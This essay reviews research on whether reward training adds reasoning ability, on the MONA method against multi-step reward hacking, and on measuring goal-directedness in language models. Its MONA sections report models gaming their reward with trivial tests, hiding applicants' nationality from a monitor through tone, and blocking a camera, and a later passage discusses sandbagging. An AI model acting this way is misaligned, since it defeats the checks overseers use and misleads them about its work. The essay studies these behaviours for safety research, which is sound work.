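To find out whether training has added solutions or only made existing ones more common, researchers let a model try each problem many times. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model with a 2% success rate per attempt has a pass@256 of about 99.4%. In practice, researchers generate $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ would include at least one of them:

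$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Training can raise a model's score when it gets one attempt at each problem and lower its score when it gets many. Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes the model much better at the first but removes its small chance of solving the second. Its average score on one attempt rises, but it can no longer solve the second problem however many attempts it gets.

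| Model | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99.4% |
| After reward training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

### Base models that overtake trained ones

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared base models, which have had only pretraining, with versions that others had trained further by rewarding correct answers. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters and were given up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The researchers also tested coding and problems with images, starting from models that had already been trained to follow instructions.

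The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problem set, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

In another experiment, Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others.

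| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After the first 150 training steps, most of the improvement was on problems the model had practised, while the range of problems it could solve kept shrinking. The range shrank partly because the model's answers became less varied. When the researchers raised the randomness of a trained model's answers to match the base model's, it solved somewhat more problems but still fewer than the base model.

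Yue and colleagues also looked at which problems each model solved. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a set of about 50 coding problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model missed.

The paper's claim that base models consistently outperform trained models with enough attempts is slightly too strong. On MATH500, an easier set of 500 problems, the models trained with each of the six algorithms compared all solved more problems than the base model at 256 attempts. But the largest lead was six problems, and for the algorithm trained longest, the lead had disappeared by step 300.

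Lucky guesses are a more serious concern. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore filtered out problems that were easy to guess, then read the base model's reasoning on the hardest remaining ones it had solved. They could judge the reasoning on six problems, and for five of those they found at least one sound solution.

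Their standard for soundness may have been lenient. One of the two AIME solutions they print as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then subtracts 805 where it should subtract 905, so the two mistakes cancel. The coding results are more convincing, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

By contrast, a model trained on written solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, outperformed its base model no matter how many attempts each was allowed. This training, called distillation, uses prediction error rather than reward, so a model can gain new abilities without itself being trained on outcomes. But DeepSeek's developers had trained R1 with reward, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could have produced the solutions without reward training.

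### Getting the same answers by sampling

If reward only makes a model favour solutions it already considers likely, code that favours those solutions directly should work about as well. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this without any further training. They took $p(x)$, the probability that a model gives to a complete answer $x$, and sampled answers in proportion to a power of it:

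$$p_\alpha(x) \propto p(x)^\alpha$$

With their choice of $\alpha = 4$, an answer twice as probable as another comes up 16 times as often.

A common shortcut, low-temperature sampling, applies the power to each token (a word or part of a word) separately, which can give different results. Suppose a solution can open with algebra, which leads to one answer with a probability of 40%, or with a diagram, which leads to three answers with a probability of 20% each. With $\alpha = 2$, low-temperature sampling compares $0.4^2$ with $0.6^2$ and opens with a diagram 69% of the time. Power sampling compares $0.4^2$ with $3 \times 0.2^2$ and opens with algebra 57% of the time. Power sampling accounts for where each opening leads, which is a rudimentary form of planning, but it favors probable answers whether or not they are correct.

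Nobody can calculate $p_\alpha$ for every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their program writes a block of text, picks a random earlier point, rewrites everything after that point, and chooses between the old version $x$ and the new version $x'$. It accepts the new one with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(x')^\alpha\, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha\, q(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

where $q(x' \mid x)$ is the chance of proposing $x'$ when the current version is $x$. The program repeats this ten times per block and never checks whether the answer is right.

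Karan and Du compared this with GRPO training on MATH problems. MATH500 comes from the same source, while HumanEval tests coding.

| Model | Test | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
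| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

For the two Qwen models, sampling came within four percentage points of reward training with GRPO on mathematics and beat it on coding. Sampling also kept the variety that GRPO lost, so it solved more problems whenever both had several attempts. It used about nine times as many tokens per answer.

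Low-temperature sampling alone accounts for well over half the gain in mathematics, so comparing with the plain-sampling column overstates the benefit of both methods. The coding comparison also disadvantages GRPO, because its training used only mathematics. Phi's coding score fell below its starting level after GRPO training, so the large gap in the last row is partly due to a bad training run.

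### Harder problems and longer training

Two papers make power sampling more practical. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe that power sampling departs from the base model mainly at a few points where the next token is very uncertain, so they save computation by rewriting mostly around those points.

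The method may not help on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested it on AIME problems with a 4-billion-parameter base model and compared it with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

| Problems | Greedy decoding | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% |
| AIME 2022–2024 (90 problems) | 11.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

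Power sampling was no better than greedy decoding, and it raised the share of responses that ended without an answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. A test of one small model on 120 problems isn't conclusive, but the result suggests that Karan and Du's method works best when the base model already tends to assign high probability to the correct solution.

According to its title, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* attributes the benefit of reward to "a few decisions the base model would not make". Guo and colleagues also find that a few decisions matter most, but the two papers differ on whether the base model's own probabilities are enough to get those decisions right.

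Other researchers claim that reward does add abilities. *ProRL* (2025) reports new abilities after longer training, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training on problems in a planned order. Both claims are plausible under GRPO, because a model that masters easier problems may begin to solve harder ones by chance, and reward can then strengthen those solutions.

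In Yue and colleagues' runs, longer training reduced the range of problems the model could solve, so length alone isn't enough to widen that range. But the model lost less of it when it generated 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8. How much reward adds therefore seems to depend on how widely the model explores. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger training runs would eventually produce a model that overtakes the base model.

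### Long tasks and real feedback

In these experiments, a model answers a self-contained problem in one go and a program marks the answer. This leaves out the long projects that Soares's argument is about.

A high pass@k is useful only if something can recognise the correct attempt. A test suite can do that for code, but nobody can run 256 versions of a ten-year drug programme and keep the best. Mistakes in the real world can also be hard or impossible to undo.

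Gains in reliability also compound over long tasks, as in the earlier example of twenty obstacles. A model with a 50% chance of completing each stage of a 30-stage project will finish about once in a billion attempts. If training raises that chance to 95%, the model will finish about 21% of the time. Training has only made an already common success more common at each stage, but the whole project has gone from practically impossible to feasible. The dispute over whether reward creates abilities or brings them out therefore matters less for long tasks than it seems.

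Real projects also produce information that wasn't in any pretraining data. Yue and colleagues suggest that reward might add more if models acted over many turns, saw the results and revised their work. But a model can read an experimental result and respond to it without receiving any reward, so a task that requires feedback doesn't necessarily require training on outcomes.

The 30-stage project also becomes much easier if someone can judge each stage as it is finished. A model that succeeds at each stage half the time then needs about two attempts per stage, or 60 in total, instead of about a billion attempts at the whole project. Feedback on individual steps, called process supervision, might therefore replace much of what training on final results provides.

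### Rewarding steps for their promise

Process supervision doesn't by itself stop a model from being trained on later results. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the reward that follows it, so the model can learn to take a step now because it makes a later step easier to score well on:

$$\text{ordinary training:}\quad \max_{a}\; \left[\, r(s_t, a) + \mathbb{E}\sum_{j>t} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, r(s_j, a_j) \right]$$

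Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the sum. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces it with an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later:

$$\text{MONA:}\quad \max_{a}\; \left[\, r^I(s_t, a) + r^A(s_t, a) \right]$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval. In practice, the program splits each recorded episode into single steps and trains on each separately. The agent can still carry out long plans, but training teaches it to take a step only if the overseer expects the step to be useful.

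MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score through a series of actions that its designers would reject if they understood them. The usual remedy is to penalise the bad behaviour, which fails when nobody notices it. MONA doesn't require anyone to notice it, because the step that sets up the hack gets no credit for the later reward.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that when a MONA agent acts, its training objective gives it no incentive to control later states or rewards. The objective does give it an incentive to influence the current approval, for example by making a useless action look promising. They also acknowledge that training can't rule out the agent pursuing a scheme of its own that its reward never encouraged.

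### Tests, loans and boxes

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In each environment, both methods used the same rewards and feedback.

In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for whether they covered the whole problem. The researchers told Gemini to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it.

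After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model learned to cheat. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Its measured reward rose, but its score on a separate set of good tests was low. The MONA model received less measured reward but wrote better programs. This held across ten runs of each method.

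The loan environment tested whether a model would hide information from a monitor. Gemini rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the rewritten version. The monitor penalised any mention of nationality. By design, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. Changing only the nationality on the applications sharply lowered this model's score. It didn't change the score of the MONA model, which did about as well as possible without using nationality.

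The hidden code developed in two stages. At first the tone would have swayed any copy of the original Gemini model. Later, the trained model became better than an untrained copy at reading its own summaries. The monitor doesn't seem to be why the model used tone, since the model still did so in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

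The third environment, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. The episode ends when a camera sees the first box go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera's view with one box and then pushed both in. With good approval, the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended, and a related version of the method trained an agent that had started out blocking the camera to stop doing so.

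These experiments clearly show that limiting credit to one step can prevent a trick that ordinary training teaches. They provide less evidence about how capable MONA agents can be, because the language-model tasks had only two steps, and in Camera Dropbox the researchers calculated approval from a policy that already solved the task perfectly. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent often needed to plan several steps ahead to do well, though some planning horizons still gave good results without cheating.

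*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a reproduction by one independent researcher, replaced the perfect approval with a learned one. It trained one model to predict how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour and another to predict the same for the cheating behaviour, and used the difference as the reward. Agents behaved as intended 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval. The failures seem to come from agents not learning the task rather than returning to cheating. Training was short, at no more than 3,072 steps, so more might help. Nobody has yet shown that a learned overseer can make the method work, even in this simple grid.

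### Approval that depends on results

MONA's protection disappears if the overseer judges a step by what it led to. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with the loan task. They scored a rewritten application by giving it to a fixed copy of a model, letting that model make the decision, and using the result as approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because tone influenced the fixed model's decision.

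Farquhar and colleagues rank the ways an overseer can judge an agent's steps roughly by safety. The safest overseer approves only steps that would help the overseer finish the task personally. A less restrictive one predicts how useful a step will be to the agent, without seeing what the agent does next. An overseer can also consult a research team or a prediction market, but traders who notice the hidden nationality may correctly predict a high reward without mentioning why. At the other extreme, an overseer who carries out every plan in the real world and rewards the result is using ordinary reinforcement learning.

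MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, for instance, a model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected output. Developers therefore have to keep steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate.

### What approval gives up

Farquhar and colleagues accept that a MONA agent will almost always earn less reward than an ordinary one. Their example is Move 37 from AlphaGo's 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol. Experts thought the move was a mistake until they saw how the game developed. An overseer who shared their initial view would have disapproved of it, and MONA would have trained the agent not to play it.

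MONA can still produce an agent that is better than its overseer. Suppose $\pi$ is the overseer's own policy, and approval equals the value the overseer would achieve after each action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the resulting agent does at least as well from every state:

$$V_{\text{MONA}}(s) \ge V_\pi(s)$$

Suppose a driver always goes home over a bridge, which takes 30 minutes. A tunnel takes 8 minutes, and the driver knows a 15-minute route home from its exit. An agent that copied the driver would take the bridge. A MONA agent would take the tunnel and get home in 23 minutes, because the driver can accurately estimate the rest of the journey. But if the driver would get lost after the tunnel, the driver's estimate would be long and the agent would avoid the tunnel, even if the agent could have found a fast way home from the exit.

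Byrnes doubts that rewarding steps that look good to people can work as well as training on results for hard problems. The overseer may not know which approach is promising, whereas training on results can reward an approach that works even if nobody understands why.

Farquhar and colleagues respond to this kind of doubt mainly by arguing that people can often judge a plan they couldn't have produced or carried out. An agent can explain its reasoning before the overseer decides, though this also gives it more opportunity to mislead. Overseers can also spend far longer on each judgement during training than they could while the system is in use.

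An overseer can also take results into account. If an experiment fails, the agent and the overseer can both see that before the next step, and the overseer can approve a change of direction. MONA only forbids rewarding or penalising the decision to run that experiment based on its failure. The agent can therefore proceed by trial and error within a project, but it misses the judgement that a system might develop from being rewarded for the results of thousands of projects.

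Nobody has measured how much that judgement helps with real research. The loss of capability should be largest where results are easy to score but good steps are hard to recognise, as in Go. In such cases ordinary reinforcement learning is also least likely to reward the wrong thing. Where the score is unreliable, a MONA agent can be safer and more useful, as it was in the programming task. Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because people could still catch and correct those systems' tricks.

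## Whether training on outcomes makes language models pursue outcomes

Rewarding a language model for results makes it better at getting them. It may also make the model more inclined to pursue results, including some that nobody asked for. Ability and inclination are easy to confuse, because a model that reaches its target more often also seems more inclined to pursue it. To test whether outcome-based training changes inclination, researchers need a measure of goal-directedness that doesn't rise just because ability does.

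### Predicting actions from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases a numerical measure on this idea, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better an observer can predict an agent's actions by assuming it has a particular goal than by guessing at random.

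An agent may pursue a goal badly, so the observer has to allow for mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues assume that the agent tends to pick actions that are better for the goal, and is otherwise as random as possible. In a Markov decision process, the predicted policy is

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q_\beta(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q_\beta(s,a')\right)}$$

Here $Q_\beta(s,a)$ is a score for how well action $a$ serves the goal, taking into account how the agent will choose later. The number $\beta$ is how consistently the agent favours good actions. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it gets closer to always choosing the best action. The observer uses whichever $\beta$ predicts the agent best:

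$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

where $U$ is the utility function that represents the goal and $|A|$ is the number of available actions.

In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese, and moves toward the cheese 80% of the time. With the best $\beta$, the observer also predicts 80%, and the average log-probability of the mouse's actual moves is −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, and the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

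A mouse that went to the cheese only 20% of the time would also score 0.19, with a negative $\beta$. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because a mouse is as unlikely to avoid the cheese that reliably by accident as it is to find it that reliably by accident. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, because the best $\beta$ halves.

MEG measures evidence for a goal, so the score depends on how much evidence the task can provide. An agent that makes twenty choices between two actions can score at most 13.9. Success at an easy task provides little evidence, because a random agent might succeed too. MacDermott and colleagues showed this in a small grid where an agent had to reach a target without being blown off a cliff. As they enlarged the target from one square to four, an optimal agent's score for that target fell.

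An algorithm also searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour. The score for this function stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the target, and a narrower goal that nobody had set predicted this better than the agent's real goal. Anyone who mistook the narrower goal for the real one would wrongly expect the agent to ignore the other target squares even if they became easier to reach.

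A theorem about maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) could help observers find signs of goal-directedness before a long project ends. If an agent can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its MEG for tomorrow's state is at least as high as its MEG for next week's outcome. To use this result, an observer must consider everything about tomorrow that carries the agent's influence forward, which is easy in a grid world but hard for an agent with internet access.

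### Following instructions and having a fixed goal

An observer has to choose which outcomes to consider as the agent's possible goals. A commenter on Soares's essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* pointed out that a chess program makes excellent plans for winning but does nothing if its opponent tips over the board. The program is strongly goal-directed with respect to the position on the board, but its MEG is zero with respect to whether the game continues, because none of its moves can affect that.

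This choice also avoids the problem Shah found in coherence theorems, that every policy maximises some utility function over its own actions. Many policies score low on MEG if the observer considers only states of the world, not actions. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that it wouldn't be very informative to measure a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes.

For a system that takes instructions, they recommend including the instruction among the variables the goal can refer to. Comparing the scores with and without the instruction helps distinguish an obedient agent from one with a fixed goal. Suppose a passenger tells a car to go to the airport on half of its trips and to the harbour on the other half, and the car chooses once between two roads.

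| Car's behaviour | MEG, destination only | MEG, instruction and destination |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 0 | 0 |
| Always obeys | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always goes to the airport | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Obeys airport instructions, but on 40% of harbour trips goes to the airport instead | 0.08 | 0.36 |

The obedient car always reaches the right place, but knowing the destination it "prefers" doesn't help predict a trip without the instruction. The car in the last row slightly prefers the airport, and that preference didn't come from the passenger. We would expect the values in the middle column to rise if outcome-based training gave models lasting goals of their own. If it only made them better at carrying out requests, the right-hand values would rise while the middle ones stayed near zero.

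Even a clear result of this kind would apply only to the situations tested. Two almost identical agents can get very different scores if they make different first moves and then spend their time in different parts of the environment. Computing MEG also requires running alternative policies in the environment, so recorded behaviour alone is not enough. MacDermott and colleagues think the calculation may be impractical in complicated settings, and their experiments used only small grids.

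### Separating effort from ability

MEG still mixes inclination with ability. A mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time may be very keen but have a poor sense of smell, or have an excellent sense of smell but be only moderately interested. The same ambiguity affects any comparison of a strong language model with a weak one.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by measuring abilities separately. Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". They give models tasks that require gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out a plan. They also test the models on the subtasks, and use those results to estimate how well each model would do on the whole task if it fully used its abilities. A score below that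 estimate suggests the model isn't fully using them.

Suppose a model has to look up the price of a part at three shops and order the cheapest. In separate tests, it finds a given price 90% of the time and correctly compares three prices 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, it should complete the task about 69% of the time. If it succeeds only 40% of the time because it often stops after one shop, its measured abilities don't explain the difference. A weaker model might succeed less often but come closer to the rate its own abilities predict, and would then count as more goal-directed.

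Everitt and colleagues built an evaluation with four main tasks and found that most models were not fully goal-directed, especially when gathering information. This fits the idea that being able to do each part of a project isn't enough to complete it, since something also has to keep the system working toward the result.

In a comment on *GDM paper*, a forum post by Everitt and Shah, one reader observed that the method works only for tasks that divide cleanly into subtasks whose results predict performance on the whole. This excludes much of the research that Soares had in mind, because nobody can list the subtasks of an unsolved problem. Another limitation is that deliberately deceiving developers would probably require a different kind of goal-directedness, with more reasoning about means and ends. The reader thought the measure might still help detect sandbagging, in which a model underperforms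 on purpose. That would work only if the model tried harder on the subtasks than on the full task, because holding back on both would also lower its estimated ability and hide the shortfall.

A high score also doesn't show that a model has any goal beyond the user's request. The score measures effort toward a given goal, so the obedient car would get the highest score. The measure is therefore useful for testing whether reward training makes a model more persistent, but not whether the model is pursuing a goal of its own when it persists.

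### A language model in a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) closely studies one model, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The researchers gave it a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from completely open to maze-like. For each combination of size and obstacle density, they generated ten grids, ran the model ten times on each, and compared its moves with the shortest routes.

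The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more obstacles. About 97% of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. But rotating, reflecting or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and goal, made no statistically significant difference. This is good evidence that the model was responding to the task and not, for example, following a habit of moving right. These changes resemble the test in which experimenters move the water in a rat's maze.

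Arghal and colleagues then added a key. In one version, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, so the model had to fetch the key first. It succeeded every time. In another version, they removed the door, which made the key useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the few moves in this version that weren't optimal, 75% were toward the key.

A third version had two equally short routes, one of which passed through a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs, although an agent with no preference for the key would have no reason to favour that route. It reached the goal in 71% of runs with the key and 76% without. With only about 100 runs of each, this difference is too small to show that the key made the model less successful.

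Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned during training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal didn't fully override this association. If so, training had given the model a weak attraction to keys that its user hadn't asked for, like the airport preference in the last row of the table. The experiment doesn't show whether the model learned this by predicting text about games or by earning reward.

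### Mistaken beliefs and weak goals

A model may take a wrong turn because it isn't pursuing the goal or because it represents the grid incorrectly. To distinguish these causes, Arghal and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each square held a wall, the goal or the model itself. The better type of probe identified about 70% of squares correctly.

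In the resulting maps, the probes labelled the true goal square correctly in 83% to 99% of cases, but they also labelled many nearby squares as the goal. On the largest grids, only 7% of the squares labelled as the goal were correct, according to Arghal and colleagues' conference poster. When the researchers picked the single most likely square, it was on average less than two steps from the true goal.

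They then calculated which moves would have been optimal if the blurred map were accurate, using the most likely positions of the model and the goal.

| Grids | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistaken moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 11 by 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 15 by 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
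| Few obstacles (density 0.2) | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| Many obstacles (density 0.6) | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| Mazes (density 1.0) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average, 58% of the model's mistakes would have been good moves if the decoded map had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many apparent failures come from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

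This is plausible, but the percentage probably exaggerates the effect. In an open grid, if the goal is above and to the right, moving up and moving right are both optimal. A map with the goal in a random place would therefore make about half of all moves look optimal. The decoded maps also explained more moves when Arghal and colleagues considered up to ten candidate positions instead of one, but more candidates give any move more chances to count as optimal. A comparison with maps taken from other grids would show how much of the agreement reflects the model's internal map.

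The model's activity also contained some information about its future moves. Before the model started reasoning in text, the best probe predicted its next move 41.5% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess. After reasoning, this rose to 66.5%. The probe predicted five moves in a row only 7.3% of the time before reasoning, and less often afterwards. Random guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time, but that is easy to beat because consecutive moves on a route often go in the same direction.

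These results show that the network contains information about the goal and a rough plan, but not that the model uses it in the form the probes found. When the researchers altered the activity where they had read this information, the model's choices didn't change. They could change its choices only by intervening across all layers, either where the model reads the grid or just before it gives its move.

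### How much depends on the observer

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It holds that a score describes how well an observer's model fits a system, rather than a property of the system alone.

Their most persuasive objection concerns how precisely the observer describes the goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any piece, any food, or an end to its hunger. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Behaviour in one maze or match often fits all these descriptions, and the observer can always produce another candidate by adding a detail. This extends the earlier finding that behaviour doesn't uniquely determine an agent's goal, because all the candidates may be reasonable here.

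Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's other examples are weaker. In one, they imagine a maze with no cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. They say this makes the definition too permissive, because any agent would then be goal-directed toward anything it can't influence. But MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent's MEG is zero for any goal the agent can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in this maze, so every behaviour ties for the maximum. That is true, but zero is still the right score, because it means there is no evidence of a goal.

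They also object that the usual mathematics assumes a single agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large. An observer can avoid this by fixing the second mouse's behaviour and treating it as part of the environment. But the score would then apply only while the second mouse kept behaving that way, which seriously limits its use for AI agents that deal with people and one another.

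Looking inside the system for its goal is also difficult. Different networks may pursue the same goal by different means, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. Part of the goal may also lie outside the network. For example, a mouse may learn to search for yellow things in surroundings where yellow things happen to be cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on mice whose brain cells track progress through a task instead of representing a specific goal, which suggests that a search for a representation of the goal may find nothing.

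They support this with an experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then tried to determine from the raw weights which task each had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance. This shows that raw weights are a bad place to look, but the networks may still have contained some trace of their task. A network that multiplies by 2 and then by 3 does the same thing as one that multiplies by −2 and then by −3, so similar behaviour can come from very different weights. Testing the networks on a few examples from each task would probably have identified most of them. Arghal and colleagues, moreover, read a model's activity while it worked rather than its weights.

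Rajcic and Søgaard recommend observing agents in realistic simulations without trying to define the agents' goals. This would help developers find harmful behaviour, but Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that a simulation based on how people use AI today may not resemble later use. An observer would still have to decide which patterns to record.

They still accept the measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. Teachers choose what to put in an exam, but we can still learn something about two students from a difference in their marks if they take the same exam under the same conditions. Likewise, if researchers fix the goals, the variables and the test environments in advance, a consistent difference in scores between two training methods reflects a difference in what the methods produce, even if neither score is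 the one true level of goal-directedness.

### Isolating the effect of outcome training

Comparing two released models can't provide this kind of evidence, because they usually differ in size, data, ability and safety training as well as in how much reward training they received. Suppose a model trained heavily on reward achieves 60% on a task where its measured skills would allow 80%, and a model trained mainly to imitate people achieves 45% where its skills would allow 50%. The reward-trained model scores higher but uses only 75% of its ability, compared with 90% for the other. Even if the reward-trained model had used the larger share of its ability, the other differences between the models would make it impossible to tell whether reward was the cause.

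A better experiment would train two copies of the same pretrained model on the same tasks, rewarding one for its results and teaching the other to predict written solutions. Researchers would then test both on tasks that neither had practised, control for any difference in ability, and vary the instructions to see whether either copy kept pursuing the same outcome.

If the written solutions came from the rewarded copy, its habits might pass to the other copy, as reasoning ability does in distillation. Similar scores would then not show that reward was unnecessary.

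Farquhar and colleagues' MONA experiments come close to this design because they changed only whether a step received credit for later reward. They therefore isolate one part of outcome-based training and show that this part can cause a model to use one action to prepare for another.

This is a narrow case of pursuing an outcome in the behaviourist sense. The tasks had only two steps, and the comparison concerns behaviour that training directly rewarded. Soares and Christiano also expect models to carry such tendencies into situations where nobody is rewarding them.

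Reward hacking could provide a test. A model that learned to cheat on programming tests might become more willing to deceive people in unrelated conversations. Researchers would then need to find out whether the reward or the cheating itself caused the change. They could train another copy to predict the same examples of cheating, without any reward. If both copies became equally deceptive, the content of the examples would be a better explanation than training on outcomes. Researchers would also need to train a copy with the same kind of reward in an environment where cheating was impossible, to find out whether pursuing results honestly has the same effect.

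Another approach is to compare networks that receive feedback at different rates. Rajcic and Søgaard describe work by Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, who trained classifiers to distinguish the internal activity of networks trained with sparse feedback from that of networks trained with dense feedback. Sparse feedback is like a reward given only at the end of a project, and dense feedback like a mark for every step. Xu and Rivera treat sparse feedback as corresponding to goal-directedness. A successful classifier would show that the two kinds of training produce different internal activity, but not that sparse feedback makes a system pursue outcomes, because Xu and Rivera already assume this in their labels.

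Arghal and colleagues studied a single finished model, so their results describe its goal-directedness but don't show which part of its training produced it. They list comparing training methods as a next step for their framework. This would be valuable because if a copy trained without reward were equally drawn to useless keys, reward couldn't be necessary for that attraction.

### Holding a goal over a long task

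Soares's argument is about long projects, while the grid tasks take at most a few dozen moves. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents keep to a goal for much longer. The agent received its goal in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before anything else, and then faced pressures that favoured competing objectives.

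The best agent, which combined a scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. All the models drifted from their goals to some extent, and they drifted more as they became more prone to pattern-matching in longer contexts.

This persistence fits Soares's claim that a system has to keep returning to its target to succeed at long tasks, but the target came from the prompt, as Christiano had suggested it could. The drift also doesn't look like a hidden goal taking over. If pattern-matching causes it, the agent loses its target because the surrounding text makes a different continuation more likely, a weakness we would expect in a system that began as a text predictor. However, the study reports only a correlation, and an agent with a competing goal might also drift more as it had more opportunities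 to pursue that goal.

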